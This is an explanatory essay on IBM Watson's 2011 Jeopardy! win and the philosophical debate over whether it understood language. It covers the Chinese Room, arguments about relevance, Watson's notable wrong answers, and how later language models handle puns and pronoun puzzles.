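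| 2016 | Studio Ousia's | High school team | Humans won |
| 2017 | The researchers' own, redesigned | Team at the same high school tournament | Computer won, 260–215 |
| 2017 | Studio Ousia's, improved | Invited human team | Computer won |

A single match is unreliable even in a better format. The researchers' program won in 2017, but the best models in their paper could answer only about 60 percent of questions even after reading them to the end, well below the best human players.

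## What the match showed about understanding

Storing and retrieving facts is easy for a computer. MIT Technology Review's *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence* (2011) explained on the day the match began that the hard part is working out what a clue is asking for, especially when it contains a pun. Many viewers reasoned from this to a larger conclusion:

1. *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns, hints and indirect wording.
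2. Nobody can answer such clues reliably without understanding them.
3. Watson answered them reliably.
4. So Watson understood them.

Cooper makes a similar argument in *Judges in Jeopardy!*, where she takes Watson's success with ambiguous clues to show that computers "have made great strides in emulating how humans think". PBS's *Meet Watson, a Formidable Jeopardy! Opponent* (2023) says Watson's algorithms can "understand and compute even the most complicated puns". IBM encouraged the idea in a 2010 promotion, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*: "Watson understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity."

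Ferrucci was usually more careful. In Science News Explores' *Watson a game-changer for science*, he said Watson was not even close to understanding language as well as people do. He explained why in a later interview, AI Podcast's *David Ferrucci*. He had only a few years to build the system and knew how hard language understanding was, so he decided at the outset that "we're not going to actually understand language to solve this problem". When one colleague thought they would need the equivalent of Maxwell's equations for question answering, Ferrucci replied that the project would fail if it depended on a discovery like that. He considers Watson a success at answering questions but "not a success in natural language understanding", which he says was never the goal.

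Most of the critics reject the idea that answering the clues takes understanding. The New Atlantis (2011) also argued that most clues contain specific words that would lead a search engine straight to the answer, and that Watson did badly on the clues that lacked such words.

Ferrucci's figures partly support this. He recalled on the podcast that for about 65 percent of clues, the answer appeared in the top 10 or 20 documents from a web search, so the answers were easier to find by searching than the clues' reputation suggests. But a program still had to pick the answer out of those documents and judge whether it was right, and even a perfect score on that 65 percent would not have been enough to compete with champions.

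### Symbols and meanings

The philosopher John Searle thought that no score could show that Watson understood. He had argued since 1980 that a computer cannot understand a language merely by running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers convince them that he speaks Chinese, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

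After the match, Searle applied this to Watson in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*. "Symbols are not meanings," Searle wrote, arguing that Watson has symbols and rules for handling them but no way to get from the symbols to what they mean.

One reply is that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system rather than in the man. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made this point years earlier in The New York Review of Books. The man in the room is only the central processor, a small part of a system that also includes the program and an enormous quantity of notes. "I understand English," Kurzweil wrote, "but none of my neurons do." Searle answered such replies by saying that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. That seems right if the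 rulebook is a thick book, but less obviously so if it is the program Kurzweil describes, which is billions of pages long and would take the man millions of years to follow.

A second reply is that performance is the only test anyone can use. We never observe other people's understanding directly, so we infer it from what they say and do. Darwinian Conservatism's *Watson's Mistakes* (2015) argues that if correct behavior is no evidence of understanding in a machine, we can't be sure that other people understand anything either. Hyman Rosen, a commenter on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?*, wrote that language is being understood "when it appears to be understood". Another commenter objected that this avoids the question of what the machine is doing and whether people do the same thing.

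Even someone who accepts the performance test should hesitate to say that Watson passed it. Alan Turing's 1950 test was a conversation in which the questioner could ask anything and follow up on the answers. Kurzweil likewise expected a competent questioner to expose a program that didn't really understand. *Jeopardy!* has no such questioner. Watson gave one short answer to each clue and never had to explain it, rephrase it or draw a conclusion from it. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), Kurzweil rates Watson's language skills somewhat below those of an educated person and says that its perfect recall made up the difference. He doubts that it could have identified the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* without documents in which other people had already discussed them.

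Watson's mistakes don't support Searle's argument. Searle would have said the same thing if Watson had answered every clue perfectly. People who think the mistakes matter need a different argument.

### Context and relevance

Stanley Fish, a literary scholar and law professor, argued in *The New York Times* that the win was "a wholly formal achievement that involves no knowledge" (quoted in The Scientist's *Speaking of Science*). He said that people understand language from inside a situation. They already have a sense of where they are, what is at stake and what they can do about it, so they don't need to build this context from separate facts. A computer has only the separate facts, and Fish thought that no number of them would ever add up to a context. He argued that writing rules for every situation wouldn't help, because something unexpected always turns up and the rules need rewriting.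 The Gift Outright's *What Computers Can't Do* (2011), which quotes the column at length, illustrates the point with a carpenter. A machine can drive a nail as well as he can, but he does it to build a house, for which he will be paid, so that he can eat.

Fish took much of this from *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 critique of artificial intelligence. Readers objected that Dreyfus had been writing about programs that followed handwritten rules, while Watson had learned from examples how to weigh its evidence. Dreyfus agreed, and in *Watson Still Can't Think*, a reply that Fish invited, he and Kelly accepted that the old arguments no longer work against the newer methods. They also called Watson's handling of puns, slang and allusions impressive.

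Kelly and Dreyfus's new argument is about relevance. They imagine a clue under "U.S. Cities" that asks what Rochester, New York, owed its growth to. The answer, the Erie Canal, is not a city. A person sees at once that this mismatch with the category doesn't matter, but that a mismatch rules out "Toronto" when the clue asks for a city. Watson had only learned from past clues that a category's title is a weak guide to the kind of answer wanted, so it tended to count such mismatches as mild evidence against an answer. Kelly and Dreyfus conclude that "past frequency is simply no guide to relevance". They say people can tell what is relevant because things matter to them, and that nothing matters to Watson.

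This describes Watson's weakness well, but it doesn't show that it was unavoidable. The missing answer in the Rochester clue is the reason a city grew, while in the other clue it is something that has a largest and a second-largest airport. A program could learn from enough examples that the second wording calls for a city, and that under this category title the city should be American. According to a reader who replied to The New Atlantis, IBM said that Watson got the airport clue right when the clue itself included the words "this US city".

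It is also unclear whether knowing what is relevant depends much on caring. A contestant who doesn't care who wins still knows that Toronto is in Canada. Kelly and Dreyfus might answer that such a person cares about other things and learned what is relevant by caring about them. People may learn it that way, but it doesn't follow that caring is the only way to learn it.

Jennings offered evidence on both sides. In his Slate essay, quoted in Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, he wrote that Watson's techniques for finding and checking answers "sounded just like mine" and that he was convinced his brain was "doing more or less the same thing". Yet Kelly and Dreyfus quote him as saying that this resemblance is an illusion and that "every so often you see the cracks". Perhaps both remarks are right about different clues. Experts often answer trivia by quick association and, when that fails,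 can think about what the clue means. But Jennings was comparing IBM's description of its software with his own impression of his thinking, and people are poor observers of how they remember things.

### The wrong answers

Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????", while Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway.

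Watson gave Toronto a confidence of only 14 percent and Chicago, its second choice, 11 percent, according to Darwinian Conservatism. IBM's researchers told Markoff that the question marks signaled this low confidence. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have buzzed in, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer. Players bet before they see the clue, so the $947 bet is not a further sign of doubt, though people sometimes cite it as one. With a lead that large, there was little reason to risk more.

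Watson gave the category title little weight because, as Ferrucci told Markoff, the training data contained many clues with "U.S. cities" in the title whose answers were countries, European cities, people or mayors. The New Atlantis adds that nothing in the clue's wording pointed strongly to Chicago. A player had to think of cities with two airports and check what each airport was named after, and Watson was much better at finding a passage that resembled the clue than at this kind of reasoning. A person might also have been stumped, but would almost certainly have guessed an American city.

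In a $1,000 clue on the first evening, contestants had to name the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Jennings guessed that he had only one hand. Watson then said, "What is leg?" Trebek accepted this, but a judge stopped the game, and after five minutes of discussion the judges ruled it wrong because the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg.

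A person who said "leg" right after Jennings's answer might well have meant that Eyser was missing a leg, not a hand. Watson could not have meant that, because it didn't receive Jennings's answer. According to Lieberman (2011) in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity". Darwinian Conservatism points out that Wikipedia's page on Eyser mentions his wooden leg without calling it an oddity. Any human reader would see that it was one. Watson had found at least most of the fact that Jennings didn't know, but unlike him, it missed what the clue required.

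"Maxwell's silver hammer" is a milder case. The category was "Beatles People", and the clue quoted a lyric about a man whose silver hammer "came down upon her head". Watson gave the title of the song, although the category and the word "his" called for the man, Maxwell. Trebek accepted the response. Lieberman notes that matching the lyrics would take a program most of the way to an answer in this category, and here it took Watson as far as the title. Plenty of people would also give the title under pressure, so this slip alone would be very weak evidence of anything.

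That error looks more significant beside the others, because the same kind keeps recurring. One clue in the second round was about paintings stolen from a Paris museum "of this art period". All three players got it wrong, but Jennings said cubism and Rutter said impressionism, which are at least artistic movements, while Watson said Picasso. Darwinian Conservatism still uses the clue to argue that the humans did no better than the machine. In the category "Computer Keys", a clue described a loose-fitting dress, and the answer was "shift". Watson said "chemise", which is a dress but not a key. Jennings, thinking of an A-line skirt, said "A", which was also wrong but is a key.

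Unlike most of the human mistakes, Watson's often didn't fit the question. Watson did check whether an answer was the right type, but the result was only one of many scores, and a strong match between the clue and a document could outweigh it. This is good evidence that Watson did not work out what a clue meant and then look for something that satisfied it. But the examples come from critics who were collecting failures, so they don't show how common such failures were.

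### The right answers

Watson also got many indirect clues right. Markoff mentions one that began "You just need a nap" and added that "you" don't have a certain sleep disorder. Watson answered narcolepsy. Ridley reports that it answered "meringue harangue" to a clue about a long, tiresome speech by a frothy pie topping. According to Scientific American, Watson was very good at "Before and After" clues, whose answers join two names or phrases through a word they share. Jennings thought Watson was good at telling from the context whether "Blondie" meant the cookie, the comic strip or the band.

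These successes show different things. The narcolepsy clue is indirect, but it contains the words "sleep disorder" and a symptom, so a program could find the answer by searching, without interpreting the joke. Rhymes and "Before and After" clues follow patterns that recur on the show. A program can split such a clue in two, answer each part and look for a pair that fits. That takes real skill with language, but the skill doesn't carry over to a pun that follows no pattern. One clue described a rapper whom Eminem had signed for far more than his name implied. Watson's top answer, 50 Cent, was right, but its confidence was too low for it to buzz.

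Several researchers thought Watson was a real advance without claiming that it understood as people do. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, told Markoff, "Cast your mind back 20 years and who would have thought this was possible?" Boris Katz of MIT, whose question-answering research contributed to Watson, told Hardesty (2011), in *The Brains Behind Watson*, that nearly all the techniques had existed for years but IBM had used them far better than anyone else. He called the result "a great achievement" but "not yet the holy grail", and he thought the blunders showed that Watson had nothing like human cognition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Discover, in *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, that even a scaled-up Watson would not have humanlike intelligence.

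### Why the buzzer can't settle this

Watson's buzzer advantage doesn't show that it failed to understand the clues, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Understanding is a matter of how a player arrives at an answer, and the buzzer only determines who gets to give one. If IBM had delayed Watson's plunger by half a second, Jennings and Rutter would have answered more clues and might have won. Watson would still have produced the same answers with the same confidences, so the case for saying it understood the clues would have been no stronger or weaker. Similarly, a person with superhuman reflexes would have an unfair advantage but would still understand English. The critics' favorite evidence, "Toronto", was Watson's response in Final Jeopardy, where nobody buzzes.

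Aaronson thought that nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people, but he was still impressed by Watson's answers.

The buzzer made Watson look more reliable. Watson mostly stayed silent when its confidence was low and usually won the buzz when its confidence was high. Viewers therefore heard most of its good answers and few of its bad ones, although an on-screen panel showed its top three choices.

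### Puns, jokes and riddles since 2011

Some critics went further and made claims about what computers in general could not do. The New Atlantis guessed that joking would be just about the last thing artificial intelligence achieved. In the Language Log post, the linguist Ben Zimmer discussed the line about "computer overlords" that Jennings added to his last response. He thought Watson might have traced it to *The Simpsons*, but that the layers of irony would have been "entirely opaque" to it. In a 2019 interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a “fraud”*, the economist Gary Smith still said that computers were helpless with any pun, joke, riddle or sarcastic remark they couldn't look up.

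Zimmer was probably right about Watson, but the general claims have not held up. Current language models, which learn by predicting missing words in enormous amounts of text, can explain Jennings's joke, write new versions of it, and explain why a loose dress is a computer key. Language models were writing passable jokes by the early 2020s, long before they could do many other kinds of human work.

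Smith blamed the "Toronto" answer on the word "its", because he thought Watson had failed to work out what it referred to. Ferrucci, who could inspect the system, gave the explanation above instead. But working out what a pronoun refers to is a real problem for computers, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had proposed it as an alternative to Turing's test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. A typical example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. People find this obvious, and the test's designers hoped that a program could not manage it by simple statistical tricks. Within about a year of Smith's interview, language models were getting roughly 90 percent of such sentences right. Few researchers took this as proof that the models understood the sentences, and many decided that the test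 had been easier than it looked.

This progress weakens the argument from relevance most, at least as a prediction. Language models learn from patterns in past text, and they easily distinguish the Erie Canal from Toronto. Past frequency has turned out to be a much better guide to relevance than Kelly and Dreyfus expected, provided that a program can learn which patterns matter in which context. The progress doesn't affect their further claim that nothing matters to a computer, or Searle's argument, which applies equally to every program.

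The performance view, by contrast, supports a stronger conclusion about today's models than about Watson, because people can question them at length. Researchers still disagree about whether the models understand. Ferrucci later founded a company, Elemental Cognition, to work on machines that understand what they read. In slides published by Chariot Solutions (2016), he defined meaning as a probabilistic mapping from symbols to "common experience". By that definition, a machine that understands must connect words to experiences that people share, as well as answer correctly.

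Replaying the 2011 match with a current model would not resolve the disagreement. The clues and their answers have been online for years, so a model could get them right from memory.
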